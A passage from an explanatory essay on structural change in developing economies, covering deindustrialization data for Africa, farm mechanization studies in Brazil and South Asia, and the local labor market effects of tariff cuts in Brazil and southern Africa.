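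Kruse and colleagues ran nearly the same regression as Rodrik. For Africa without Mauritius, they found that manufacturing's share of jobs was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s, after allowing for income and population. That would recover over half of the 3.5-point loss Rodrik found for Africa. They then made their data more like Rodrik's, one step at a time, to see why the results differed.

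| Data for sub-Saharan Africa, without Mauritius | 2010s compared with 1990s, in points |
|---|---|
| All African countries in the new database | +1.9 |
| Only the African countries Rodrik used | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Same countries, with the older employment and output levels | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Same again, with the older income and population figures | −1.8 |

Whether Africa's trend is up or down depends on which countries and which release of the statistics one uses. Some of the revisions were very large. Nigeria's measured economy, for example, almost doubled when the country recalculated its national accounts. The employment data are no more reliable. Ethiopia's labor force surveys show manufacturing jobs growing 2.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2013, or about a quarter in total. Its surveys of small-scale industry show growth of 14.6 percent a year between 2006 and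 2014, enough to nearly triple the number of jobs. Kruse and colleagues combined several surveys to get an estimate. Their newer sources probably capture small businesses better, but the African recovery is too small, and the data too uncertain, to treat it as settled. The evidence for Latin America's decline is stronger, since the estimated effect is negative in every version they tried.

Rodrik also noted that manufacturing's share of jobs has rarely risen again after falling, which is a reason to expect few recoveries. *A manufacturing (re)naissance?*, the later journal version, describes the revival as occurring in several middle-income countries since the 2000s. For sub-Saharan Africa it describes a "naissance" instead, a term that fits countries that never had many factories.

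### Which firms hired

Kruse and colleagues estimated employment in small unregistered manufacturing firms by subtracting employment in firms covered by official industrial surveys from total manufacturing employment. In 12 African countries, excluding Mauritius, the unregistered firms' share of all jobs was 1.1 points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s, while the registered firms' share was 0.4 points lower. The opposite happened with output, where the unregistered firms' share fell by 2.1 points and the registered firms' share rose by 2.2. In developing Asia, neither kind of firm clearly dominated. Because the figures for unregistered firms are remainders, they also include any error in the totals.

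Company-level evidence from Tanzania and Ethiopia fits this pattern. In *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2025), Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik found that larger firms became more productive without hiring many more people, while small firms took on workers without becoming more productive. They attribute this to large firms' use of machinery developed for richer countries, which gives them far more equipment per worker than one would expect where labor is so cheap. Firms that want to export may have little choice, because buyers expect a quality and consistency that hand methods cannot easily match.

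Manufacturing output per worker across Africa grew by only 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s, according to Kruse and colleagues. Factory jobs grew mainly in countries that do not specialize in exporting manufactures, so the researchers think small workshops were probably making cheaper goods for local buyers. These workshops can employ people who have lost jobs, but they lack the rising productivity and foreign customers that made East Asia's factories a labor-absorbing sector.

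### Where people leaving farms went

Even in developing Asia, manufacturing absorbed only a small part of the employment that shifted out of farming. The table uses regional averages from Kruse and colleagues. The last column is the remainder, mostly services and construction.

| Change in share of jobs, 1990 to 2018, in points | Farming | Manufacturing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Asia | −23.3 | +3.4 | +19.9 |
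| Sub-Saharan Africa | −19.2 | +1.2 | +18.0 |
| Middle East and North Africa | −13.8 | −1.4 | +15.2 |
| Latin America | −12.2 | −3.8 | +16.0 |

Cities can grow substantially without industry. Gollin, Jedwab and Vollrath, in *Urbanization with and without Industrialization* (2016), compared 116 developing countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that those exporting more natural resources were more urban. They distinguish "production cities", where people make goods to sell elsewhere, from "consumption cities", where most people sell services to one another and to those who live off income from oil or minerals. Living conditions tended to be worse in the resource exporters' cities. A resource boom can also contribute to the loss of manufacturing by raising local costs and drawing workers away from factories. The link between resource exports and urbanization is a correlation across countries,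 though world demand for a mineral is less likely to depend on local urban policy than most variables economists compare.

McMillan and Rodrik (2011) measured what such movements do to a country's productivity. They split the change in output per worker, *ΔY*, into two parts:

$$\Delta Y = \sum_i \theta_{i,0}\,\Delta y_i + \sum_i y_{i,1}\,\Delta \theta_i$$

*y* is output per worker in sector *i*, *θ* is that sector's share of all workers, and 0 and 1 mark the first and last year. The sum containing *Δy* is the gain within sectors, weighted by each sector's share of workers in the first year. The sum containing *Δθ* is structural change, the effect of workers moving between more and less productive sectors.

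Suppose a country has 100 workers. Twenty work in factories and produce 10 units each, and eighty do informal work and produce 2 units each. New machines raise output per factory worker by a quarter.

| | Factory workers | Output of each | Informal workers | Output of each | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 10 | 80 | 2 | 3.60 |
| Factories keep everyone | 20 | 12.5 | 80 | 2 | 4.10 |
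| Four leave, and each produces 2 | 16 | 12.5 | 84 | 2 | 3.68 |
| Four leave and add nothing | 16 | 12.5 | 84 | 1.9 | 3.60 |

In the third row, the gain within sectors is 0.50, and structural change offsets 0.42 of it. The fourth row shows Lewis's surplus labor, where newcomers only divide up existing informal sales. The factories are 25 percent more productive, but the country's total output does not rise.

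McMillan and Rodrik found that structural change had lowered productivity growth in Latin America and Africa since 1990 and raised it in Asia. In a 2014 paper with Íñigo Verduzco-Gallo, they found that structural change had begun to raise productivity growth in Africa after 2000. The productivity gain from workers moving into African manufacturing has since shrunk. In the averages of Kruse and colleagues, the sector's productivity relative to the whole economy, measured as its share of output divided by its share of workers, fell from about 1.6 in 2010 to 1.3 in 2018.

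The decomposition probably overstates how much a country gains when workers change sectors, because it counts each of them as producing as much as the average worker already in the new sector. Factory workers may have more schooling or work longer hours than street vendors, so part of the gap in output could remain after a vendor moves to a factory. Kruse and colleagues could not correct for hours because most of the available data cover only formal jobs.

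### Whether services can replace factories

If most people leaving farms end up in services, a lot depends on whether that work can become more productive. Rodrik doubted for years that it could, but is much more hopeful in *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (Rodrik, 2026). Between 2000 and 2024, output per worker in the United States grew by 3 percent a year in food service, 2.9 percent in retail and 4.4 percent in wholesale trade, against 0.2 percent in manufacturing. Rodrik argues that something similar is already happening in poorer countries, in restaurants, shops, deliveries and ride-hailing.

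The best-known evidence comes from India, where Fan, Peters and Zilibotti (2023) studied the years from 1987 to 2011. Official statistics provide little information on whether a shop or restaurant has improved, and a service sector can grow simply because people have become richer and buy more services. The economists therefore used household data and a model to separate the effect of higher incomes from that of rising productivity. They concluded that productivity growth in consumer services, such as retail and restaurants, had raised living standards substantially. This conclusion depends on how much of the sector's growth the model attributes to higher incomes.

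Rodrik concludes that India's less-educated majority gained mainly from local services such as shops and restaurants, while information technology helped graduates. But Fan, Peters and Zilibotti also found that the gains went disproportionately to well-off people in cities. Better shops and restaurants are worth most to people who can afford to use them, and much less to a farm laborer. They are therefore a much weaker replacement for factory work, which paid people with little schooling directly.

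Rodrik also cites a 2025 International Monetary Fund report in which an additional worker in India adds more output in services than in manufacturing. That comparison covers all services, including software and finance, where most people leaving farms cannot get jobs. The gap exists partly because productivity in Indian factories has stalled.

In Rodrik's model of an economy that trades little, productivity growth can reduce factory jobs, and services that sell only to local customers face the same risk. Rodrik's slides include American projections for 2024 to 2034 in which the number of cashiers falls by 9.9 percent while jobs for fast-food and counter workers grow by 6.1 percent, although productivity has been rising quickly in both industries. Local services can absorb workers while becoming more productive only if customers' incomes keep growing, and that growth may have to come from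 outside those services.

Some economists still prefer manufacturing. *Manufacturing led growth* (2024), a brief from the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, points out that manufacturers learn as they expand and create business for their suppliers and customers. Rodrik replies that export factories now import most of their parts and so create little business for local suppliers. Colombia's discount grocery chains D1 and Ara, by contrast, buy almost everything locally, and Rodrik reports that such chains have raised formal employment in manufacturing and farming by several percentage points without reducing employment overall. Amodio and colleagues put more weight on services that can be sold abroad, such as logistics and business services, where poor countries are often furthest behind and so have the most room to catch up. They expect local services to add jobs around these industries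 even if productivity in local services does not rise.

No country has yet shown that local services can do what factories did in South Korea or Taiwan. According to Rodrik, nearly all the countries that kept up growth of at least 4.5 percent a year for three decades were industrializing rapidly, except for a few small, resource-rich countries such as Botswana. Rodrik accepts in his slides that growth based on services will be slower, although it might be more inclusive.

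## Studies of farm mechanization in Brazil, South Asia and Africa

Studies of farm mechanization can often separate a technology's effects from everything else that happened to a country better than cross-country data can. A new seed or machine may suit one district's soil or slopes but not its neighbor's, while both share a government, a currency and a trade policy. These studies examine what happened when farms, which Lewis saw as the largest store of surplus labor, needed fewer people. The most detailed ones come from Brazil.

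### Soy, maize and factory jobs in Brazil

Brazilian farmers had to till their fields to clear weeds before sowing ordinary soy. Genetically engineered soy tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can skip tilling, sow into the remains of the last crop and spray later. The seeds went on sale in the United States in 1996. Smugglers were bringing them into Brazil from Argentina before Brazil legalized them in 2003, and by the 2011–12 season they covered 85 percent of the country's soy land. Employment on soy farms fell from 29 workers per 1,000 hectares in 1996 to 17 in 2006.

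Over the same years, more maize farmers planted a second crop straight after the summer harvest. This takes fertilizer, herbicide and tractors, but also more workers, because the same field is sown and harvested twice.

Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli (2016), in *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation*, used the two crops to test whether more productive farms push workers into industry. Older theories disagreed. In a closed economy, richer farmers buy more factory goods. In an economy open to trade, better farming can draw workers away from factories, because the country can sell the extra crops abroad. The three economists argued that the answer depends on whether the technology saves labor or land. Their model of farm output is, in slightly simplified form,

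$$Q = \left[\gamma\,(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,(A_T T)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*L* is the number of farm workers, *T* is the amount of land, and *γ* is a weight. *A_L* measures how much each worker can do, and *A_T* how much each hectare can yield. The elasticity of substitution between land and labor is *σ*. Crops sell at the world price, so a bigger harvest does not make them cheaper. A rise in *A_T* always increases the demand for farm workers, while a rise in *A_L* reduces it only if *σ* is smaller than land's share of farm output.

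The extreme case, where *σ* is close to zero and each hectare needs a fixed amount of work, shows why. If a 1,000-hectare farm needs 30 workers, doubling the area each worker can cover reduces that to 15, while growing two crops a year instead of one raises it to 60.

To measure which places stood to gain, the economists used estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization of the soy yields that each area's soil and climate could support, first with traditional methods and then with modern seeds, chemicals and machines. Local factories cannot affect the difference between the two estimates, but they might affect what farmers plant. A booming factory could draw workers off the land, and farmers short of labor might then switch to soy. Where potential soy yields rose most, farmers planted more engineered soy and less of the ordinary kind.

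The table converts their estimates for 4,149 municipalities into the effect of a potential yield gain one standard deviation larger, which is 0.85 tons per hectare for soy and 1.8 for maize. The job, wage and migration figures cover 2000 to 2010, and the farm output figures cover 1996 to 2006.

| Effect of a larger gain in potential yield | Soy (saves labor) | Second-season maize (saves land) |
|---|---|---|
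| Value of output per farm worker | +11% | −6% |
| Farming's share of jobs | −1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Manufacturing's share of jobs | +1.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Number of manufacturing jobs | +17% | −7% |
| Manufacturing wages | −2% | +3% |
| Services' share of jobs | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Net migration into the municipality | −1.1 points | +1.1 points |

In the average municipality, farming's share of jobs fell by 6.4 points over the decade, so 1.8 points is a sizable part of that decline. At least 60 percent of the gain in manufacturing's share came from industries that neither process soy or maize nor supply farms.

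Factory wages fell by about 2 percent relative to other places, whereas in the basic model factories can hire any number of people without lowering pay. So the factories took in the newcomers partly because labor had become cheaper.

Local services did not grow, although soy had made landowners richer. Bustos and colleagues suggest that many owners lived and spent their money elsewhere. Family farms covered only 15 percent of the land on farms that mainly grew soy. Income per person rose more in municipalities with many family farms, but even there the share of jobs in services did not rise.

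A comparison of municipalities cannot detect an effect that reaches all of them equally, such as soy profits spent in São Paulo or Rio, or spread through federal taxes. The average municipality is also small and rural, and when the economists gave more weight to municipalities with more workers, the effect of farm productivity on farming's share of jobs shrank to a third of its size. They calculate that soy explains 24 percent of the differences between municipalities in how fast farming's share fell and 31 percent of the differences in manufacturing's growth, but those figures compare standard deviations. As shares of the variance they would be about 6 and 10 percent, so most of the variation had other causes.

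### The kind of factory that hired

Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues (2023), in *Industrialization without Innovation*, studied the soy regions again to see which industries had hired and what happened to those industries. They divided Brazil into 557 microregions, each a group of neighboring municipalities that approximates a local labor market.

Almost 90 percent of Brazilian farm workers in 2000 had not finished eighth grade. In areas where potential soy yields rose by one standard deviation more, the share of workers with this little schooling who worked in farming fell by 2.4 percentage points, and the share in manufacturing rose by 2.2 points. In yearly records of formal jobs, the movement into factories starts around 2002, speeds up around 2004 and then levels off without reversing. The 2016 study had found people leaving individual municipalities, but the researchers found no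 significant migration between microregions, so many of the people who moved may have gone only to a nearby town.

The newcomers went almost entirely to industries that spend little on research and development, such as meat processing and tobacco, where employment grew by about 17 percent. Industries that spend more, such as medical equipment and pharmaceuticals, did not grow.

In factories with at least 30 employees, the workforce grew by 7 percent and the capital stock by almost 18 percent, but output per worker was about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The 10 percent gap is relative to less exposed regions, so productivity in the soy regions may still have risen, only more slowly. Even so, the result is strange, since the average worker had more equipment than before.

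The shift toward low-research industries explains at most 8 percent of the slowdown. The arrival of farm workers explains more. Those who took formal jobs in these industries earned 27 percent less than the people already there, and 12 percent less than colleagues of similar age and education. If pay reflects productivity, they account for at most 25 to 42 percent of the slowdown in the industries that hired them. But their arrival cannot explain why high-research industries also slowed down, because few farm workers moved into them.

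The researchers think those industries lost some of their reason to innovate once cheap labor made the other industries more attractive. To test this, they searched the official descriptions of more than 2,500 occupations for tasks such as developing products or improving processes, and classed 251 as innovative. In the high-research industries of the soy regions, wage spending on these occupations fell 20 percent relative to other regions. Some of these workers moved to low-research industries, and a third of those who moved stopped doing innovative work. The measure is based on workers and pay rather than inventions, but it closely tracks research spending and patenting across industries.

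Bustos and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bustos, Garber and Ponticelli, which found that savings deposits grew where soy technology advanced, but that banks lent most of the money outside those areas, to manufacturing and service firms in cities. Brazil's landowners saved, as Lewis expected, but much of the investment went to places where the displaced workers did not live.

For a farm laborer with four years of schooling, a job in a meatpacking plant may still have been a real improvement. Comparing these workers' wages with those of their factory colleagues does not show how much better the job paid than farm work. The soy regions got the hiring that a labor-absorbing sector provides, but not the fast productivity growth.

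### Where the cane cutters went

Workers in Brazil used to cut sugarcane by hand after burning the fields, which removed the straw and drove off snakes. In 2002 the state of São Paulo passed a law to phase out burning. Mill owners also had reasons to stop, since unburned straw can fuel power plants. Machines now harvest 92 percent of Brazil's cane, but only 27 percent in the northeast.

*Socioeconomic Effects of Proalcool* (Moraes and Gilio, 2026) reviews fifty years of Brazil's ethanol program and traces how mechanization affected formal employment. The cane harvest grew by 18 percent between 2008 and 2024, while formal jobs in the fields fell by almost half. The review's figures for the whole industry, including mills and offices, show which workers lost out in the first eight years.

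| Years of schooling | Formal jobs, 2008 | Formal jobs, 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 99,925 | 38,876 | −61% |
| 1 to 5 | 610,853 | 248,294 | −59% |
| 6 to 9 | 329,496 | 211,846 | −36% |
| 10 to 12 | 211,693 | 252,306 | +19% |
| 13 or more | 31,291 | 43,589 | +39% |

The industry cut about ten jobs held by people with less than ten years of schooling for every one it added for people with more. There was some new work for tractor drivers, mechanics and harvester operators, but far too little, and companies' retraining programs reached few of the people who had lost their jobs.

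Moraes and Gilio also used the labor ministry's records to find out where the field workers of 2008 were by 2016. Out of every 100, 58 no longer had a formal job. About 21 had formal jobs in other industries, 4 had moved to the sugar industry's mills or offices, and the remaining 17 or so were apparently still in the fields.

Machines did not cause all 58 of those exits. About 30 percent of the industry's mill and office workers also left formal employment over the same years, through retirement, illness, dismissal or a move into informal work. Brazil was in a severe recession by 2016, and ethanol producers had struggled since the late 2000s with government controls on gasoline prices. Field workers had less schooling, so they would probably have had a harder time than office staff even without harvesters. The records also do not show whether a cutter who left formal employment retired or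 now sells fruit by the roadside.

Studies that compare places find much better outcomes. *Industrializing Agriculture* (Costa, Lima and Nunes, 2025) compares areas of São Paulo between 2000 and 2010. It uses the slope of the land to predict where machines would spread, since harvesters need fairly flat ground. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanization raised employment in factories linked to farming by 3.5 percentage points, mostly among unskilled workers. Household incomes rose by 19 percent and poverty fell by 14 percent. Other kinds of industry did not expand.

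*How São Paulo's sugarcane burning ban drove economic and social development* (Mansur and Galvão, 2026) appears to describe a later version of this research, covering 393 municipalities. It attributes 77 percent of the fall in farm employment to mechanization and 74 percent of the growth in industrial employment to the expansion of farm-based industry, mainly sugar and ethanol. Unemployment fell by around 24 percent and child labor by nearly 10 percent in the municipalities that mechanized most. The income gain, however, is only about 6 percent, so its size remains uncertain.

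The two kinds of study can both be right, partly because of timing. The mills grew fast from 2000 to 2010, helped by cars that run on either gasoline or ethanol, which went on sale in 2003. Between 2000 and 2012, employment tripled at ethanol plants and grew by about 150 percent at sugar mills. Cutters who lost work in that period had an expanding employer nearby, but those who lost it in 2014 usually did not.

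The other reason is that many cutters did not live in São Paulo. About 70 percent came from other states, mostly in the poor northeast, according to the Manitoba Co-operator's *Mechanical sugar harvest increases unemployment in Brazil*, a news report from the period when machines had just begun to cut more than half the harvest. It describes rising unemployment in Princesa Isabel, a faraway town that had sent cutters south. If such a town loses the wages of its seasonal migrants, a comparison of São Paulo's municipalities will not measure the loss. São Paulo may even look better off, since poor migrants who stop coming no longer count among its poor. Some returning cutters could still cut cane by hand in the northeast, where pay is lower.

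Mansur and Galvão overstate the case when they write that workers left the fields "but were absorbed by factories". Factories hired about as many people as one would hope, but records for 2008 to 2016 suggest that few of those hired were former cutters.

### Tractors and tenants in South Asia

Brazil's soy and cane workers mostly lost wages. In South Asia, many of the people who lost work to tractors were tenants, so they also lost the land they farmed.

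In the late 1960s, landowners in Pakistan bought tractors with credits from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries on easy terms. McInerney and Donaldson evaluated these loans for the World Bank in *The consequences of farm tractors in Pakistan* (1975). According to a later review, *Farm mechanization in Pakistan*, they questioned whether rapid mechanization suited the country's typical farm sizes and crops. The government went ahead with mechanization anyway. Imports rose from about 4,000 tractors a year between 1966 and 1975 to about 15,000 a year afterwards, and the tractors got bigger. A survey of farms in Punjab in 1978 and 1979 generally supported the earlier findings about how tractor owners behaved.

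Owners of mechanized farms in Pakistan evicted tenants on a large scale to farm the land themselves, and they also bought and rented more land. Tractors let them manage a much bigger area than they could when they had to supervise plowmen with bullocks, and they kept the harvest that had gone to tenants.

Surveys of these farms can hide a loss of work, because tractor farms used more hired labor per acre than farms that plowed with bullocks. Suppose an owner farms 40 acres with 20 days of hired labor per acre and rents out 60 acres to tenants, whose families put in 50 days per acre. The estate provides 3,800 days of work a year. The owner then buys a tractor, takes back the 60 acres and hires 25 days of labor per acre on all 100. Hired labor per acre rises by a quarter, but total work falls by a third, to 2,500 days. The remaining jobs were also worse, because tractor farms relied less on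 permanent workers and more on casual ones. A family that had farmed a plot on shares might end up competing for day labor on it.

It is unclear whether higher output made up for this. In *The economics of tractors in South Asia*, Binswanger (1978) called the dispute over tractors in low-wage countries one of the "most virulent and emotional" of the previous twenty years, despite a large number of farm surveys. In Pakistan, some surveys found clearly higher wheat yields on tractor farms, and others found no consistent difference. Landowners who could borrow for a tractor probably already had more water, fertilizer and money, so tractors may not have caused the higher yields even where the difference was real. Replacing bullocks does free the land that grew their fodder.

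Subsidized credit made the problem worse. It lowers the price of a machine for the landowner but does not reduce the tenants' losses. Some owners will then buy tractors that would not pay for themselves at market interest rates, and evict tenants as a result.

Technology that saves land can also displace tenants. Motorized wells, which let farmers irrigate more, led to evictions in Pakistan much as tractors did, because anything that makes land more valuable gives the owner a reason to take it back. In India, the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution seem to have kept people in farming. Foster and Rosenzweig, cited by Bustos and colleagues, found that manufacturing grew more slowly in villages with larger gains in crop yields, similar to the effect of maize in Brazil. Whether people who stay on the land do better therefore depends partly on their right to remain there.

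Smaller machines may do less harm. Over the past fifty years, single-cylinder diesel engines have spread widely in parts of South Asia. The same kind of engine can run a water pump, a two-wheel tractor, a riverboat or a cart. Small farmers can hire these machines by the day, so they can mechanize without selling their land to someone with a larger farm. Owners can also earn money outside the farming season by using the machines to carry goods or passengers.

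### Why state tractor schemes failed in Africa

Many African governments imported tractors in the first decades after independence and rented them to farmers through state agencies at low prices. Most of these agencies lost money, and many closed. Poor maintenance and a lack of spare parts contributed, but the main problem was that farmers had little reason to pay what a tractor cost.

Suppose hoeing a hectare takes 20 days of labor at 1.50 dollars a day, or 30 dollars, and plowing it by tractor costs 50 dollars in fuel, repairs, wages and wear. A farmer who has to pay the full price will keep hoeing by hand. If the state plows for 20 dollars, the farmer hires the tractor, the state loses 30 dollars per hectare, and laborers lose 20 days of work. At a wage of 3 dollars a day, hoeing costs 60 dollars and the tractor is cheaper even without a subsidy. Wages rise that far when other employers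 compete for farm workers. Some economists therefore warned as early as the 1960s that tractors would rarely benefit a country as a whole until many of its people had left farming.

Land was also plentiful in much of the continent. Farmers there often cleared a plot, cropped it for a few years and moved on, leaving tree stumps that would break a plow. They could grow more by clearing more land, but were often limited by how much work they could do in the busiest few weeks of the season.

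Labor can be scarce in the planting weeks even where it is abundant for the rest of the year. A tractor that arrives after the planting rains is worth much less than one that arrives before them. Cossar (2019) treats a shortage of labor or time as the reason farmers adopt machines, and asks what happens to those who cannot get a tractor during the season. Cossar uses a sudden increase in the supply of tractors to separate their effect from that of the fertilizer and improved seed that often arrive with them. Simply comparing farmers who hire tractors with those who don't cannot separate these effects, because farmers who hire tractors can usually also afford fertilizer and improved seed.

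### Women's work and the next generation

Mechanization can affect men and women differently because on many farms they do different tasks. In much of South Asia and Africa, men usually plow and women do much of the weeding. A tractor that plows deeply can leave fewer weeds, so it can replace some of women's paid weeding as well as men's plowing. If a family instead uses the tractor to plant a larger area, women may have more weeding to do, often unpaid. Herbicides replace weeding directly.

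Losing farm work can also affect men and women differently. A man who no longer plows may find casual construction work in a nearby town. Where custom or child care keeps women close to home, a woman who no longer weeds may stop earning, and she probably won't be counted as unemployed.

As harvesters spread in Brazil's cane fields, more women operated machines. Machine operators had more schooling and higher wages than cutters, but there were few such jobs, and cutters with little schooling, whether men or women, were unlikely to get one.

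Some of the benefit came a generation later. Moraes and Gilio report that in 2012, cane workers averaged 5 years of schooling and their children 8.4. Of the cane workers' children, 29 percent worked in farming, 35 percent in services and 21 percent in industry. Among the children of other farm workers, 43 percent worked in farming.

Mechanization explains little of that difference. Cane workers earned 45 percent more than farm workers in general, and 87 percent of them had formal jobs, compared with 34 percent of all farm workers. Their children probably did better partly because the parents had steady pay and legal protection. By 2012, harvesters were already eliminating those jobs.

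## Studies of import competition and industrial robots

The Brazilian soy studies compared places that suited a new seed with places that did not. Economists who study import competition similarly compare places that had different mixes of industries before tariffs fell, in what they call local labor market studies.

### Measuring a region's exposure

Suppose a government cuts the tariff on clothing, which makes imported clothes 20 percent cheaper, and leaves the crop tariff unchanged. In region A, 75 percent of the workers who make tradable goods (goods that can be sold outside the region) sew clothes and 25 percent farm. In region B, 25 percent sew and 75 percent farm. Region A's exposure is 0.75 × 20, or 15 points, and region B's is 0.25 × 20, or 5 points.

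| | Region A | Region B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the tariff cut, in points | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Change in the share of adults in informal work, in points | +7 | +3 | 4 |

If the two regions are otherwise alike, the extra 10 points of exposure caused the extra 4 points of informal work. Real studies compare hundreds of regions and check whether the more exposed ones were already declining.

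Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, applied the method to Brazil. Their measure for region *r*, the regional tariff reduction, is

$$RTR_r = -\sum_i \beta_{ri}\,\Delta\ln(1+\tau_i), \qquad \beta_{ri} = \frac{\lambda_{ri}/\varphi_i}{\sum_j \lambda_{rj}/\varphi_j}$$

Here *τ* is an industry's tariff, *λ* is the industry's share of the region's workers before the reform, and *φ* is the share of the industry's costs that does not go to labor. Dividing by *φ* gives more weight to industries where labor is a larger share of costs.

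Brazil had kept very high trade barriers for nearly a century when a new president, Fernando Collor, abolished most import bans without warning in March 1990. Average tariffs then fell from 30.5 percent to 12.8 percent by 1995. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming lost almost none. The industries with the highest tariffs got the largest cuts, and that pattern of protection dated from 1957, so the government was probably not singling out industries that were already failing. A region at the 90th percentile of exposure faced a tariff reduction of 10.7 points and one at the 10th percentile faced 0.2, so the results below compare regions about 10 points apart.

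### Twenty years of losses in Brazil

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used labor ministry records to follow 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who had formal jobs in tradable industries in December 1989. The study measured each person's exposure by the region where they worked in 1989, even if they later moved. Workers from a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs between 1990 and 2010 than similar workers elsewhere. The average time in formal jobs was 125 months. They also lost formal earnings worth 1.8 years of their old pay, although their total loss was probably smaller because the records do not cover informal earnings.

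In a companion article, *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), the same two economists found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten. Standard theory predicts that people will leave places with poor prospects until the earnings gap between regions disappears. But workers from hard-hit regions were no more likely than others to take a formal job elsewhere, and those regions' working-age populations did not shrink.

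Dix-Carneiro and Kovak trace the growing gap to investment. When the tariff falls, factory owners in a hard-hit region let their machines wear out and invest elsewhere, so the remaining workers have less equipment each year. As businesses close, those that stay also lose the benefits of having other firms nearby, which lowers their productivity further.

Workers who started out in services and other nontradable industries also lost formal work, although their employers did not compete with imports. They spent 5.7 fewer months in formal jobs, a little over half the loss of the first group. In regions with small tariff cuts, these workers often moved into tradable industries, but in hard-hit regions they did so less and less. A program that compensates only workers in industries facing imports, as Trade Adjustment Assistance does in the United States, would not cover them.

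Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used the census to see what people did when they were not in formal jobs. The census covers everybody but does not track individuals over time. The table shows how a region differed from others if its tariff cut was 10 points larger. The formal earnings gap for 2000 is one third of the 2010 gap, based on the companion article.

| Difference in a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut | By 2000 | By 2010 |
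|---|---|---|
| Share of adults without work | +3.0 points | no clear effect |
| Share of adults in informal work | a somewhat smaller rise | +5.3 points |
| Informal earnings | −4.3% | no clear effect |
| Formal earnings | about −5% | −15.9% |

In the 1990s more people in the hard-hit regions were without work. By 2010 employment there had recovered, entirely through informal work. The pattern also holds within birth cohorts across the three censuses, so it does not come from a change in who lived in these regions. Many of those who lost formal jobs apparently went years without work before settling for informal work. The increase in informal work was mostly in jobs with an employer in the first decade and in self-employment in the second. Most of the growth was in tradable industries, so these people were more often making or growing things than selling them.

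Nobody moved away, and informal pay fell at first, as in the rows of the Harris–Todaro example where people cannot go home. Informal pay had recovered by 2010, which is harder to explain because more people were competing for the work. The people pushed out of formal jobs may have been more skilled than other informal workers in ways the census does not record, which would have raised average informal pay.

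Earlier research on Brazil found little effect of tariffs on informality, mainly because it compared manufacturing industries with each other. A machinist who leaves a car parts plant to repair tractors off the books drops out of that comparison, but a comparison of regions would still include them if they stayed in the area.

### How labor inspection changed the outcome

Whether people could turn to informal work also depended on how strictly the government enforced labor law. Brazilian inspectors drive to firms from local labor offices, so a firm far from an office is less likely to get a visit. In *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade*, Ponczek and Ulyssea (2021) compared regions with strict and loose enforcement between 1991 and 2000, using distance to offices that existed before the tariff cuts as their measure of enforcement.

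After a large tariff cut of about 10 points, informality rose by 10 points in regions far from a labor office, and the share of people without work hardly changed. In regions close to an office, informality rose by only 3 points, but the share without work rose by 3.9 points. Ponczek and Ulyssea then estimated the effects on low-skilled workers using the number of inspections itself, which they predicted from distance to a labor office.

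| Effect of a large tariff cut on low-skilled workers, in points | 0.9 inspections per 100 firms | 17.2 inspections per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Informality | +12.1 | no effect |
| Share without work | no effect | +10.3 |

The two increases are about the same size. Inspection seems to have had little effect on how many low-skilled people a tariff cut pushed out of formal work, but a large effect on whether they then worked informally or not at all. Informality did not rise among high-skilled workers, and their losses of work were much smaller.

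Formal firms also survived in greater numbers where inspections were rare, because a struggling firm could cut costs by paying its staff off the books instead of closing. Some firms did this, so formal employment fell more in these regions than in those with strict enforcement.

Because labor offices are not placed at random, regions far from one may differ in ways other than enforcement, such as being remote. Ponczek and Ulyssea's results held when they controlled for distance to the state capital, local government spending and earlier levels of informality. Their data stop in 2000, when many people in Brazil's hard-hit regions were still without work. By 2010 the employment gap between those regions and the rest of the country had closed, so loose enforcement may mostly have brought forward a move into informal work that would have happened anyway. Sparing a poor family several years without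 income is still a large benefit, but the breadwinner ends up without a pension or severance pay.

### South Africa, Botswana and India

After South Africa cut its tariffs following the end of apartheid in 1994, informal work did not absorb the people who lost jobs. Erten, Leight and Tregenna (2019), in *Trade liberalization and local labor market adjustment in South Africa*, compared about 360 districts between 1994 and 2004. Where tariffs fell more, both formal and informal jobs in tradable industries declined. Displaced workers gave up looking for work or left the labor force rather than moving to other industries or regions, and more of them drew government transfers. Pay did not change for those who kept their jobs.

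In slides on the same study, Erten and colleagues estimate that the average tariff cut, 10.6 percentage points, lowered the probability of having a job by 2.6 points, or 6.2 percent. Manufacturing employment fell by nearly a quarter. About half of the lost jobs were formal jobs in factories, and the other half were informal, about three quarters of them in farming. South Africa's tariff cuts explain about half of the fall in tradable employment in the median district but only 11 percent of the rise in unemployment, counting people who had stopped looking for work.

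The losses in South Africa lasted, as they did in Brazil. Bastos and Santos (2022), in *Long-run effects of trade liberalisation on local labour markets*, tracked municipalities from 1996 to 2011 and found that the effect on earnings was larger in the longer term. Manufacturing's share of formal non-farm jobs fell from 16.4 percent in 2006 to 12.5 percent in 2015, according to Polity's *How tariffs on manufacturing affect employment in the services sector* (2026), which concludes that services cannot absorb the displaced workers under current tariff policy.

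Neighboring Botswana belongs to the same customs union as South Africa, so South Africa's decisions also lowered Botswana's tariffs. McMillan and McCaig (2019), in *Trade Liberalization and Labor Market Adjustment in Botswana*, found that more people went to work in informal firms or for themselves, with mixed evidence on unemployment. The two countries thus had different outcomes after the same tariff cuts. South Africa already had one of the highest unemployment rates in the world, which means that informal work was not absorbing people there before the reform either. Transfers may also have allowed some families to live without a wage.

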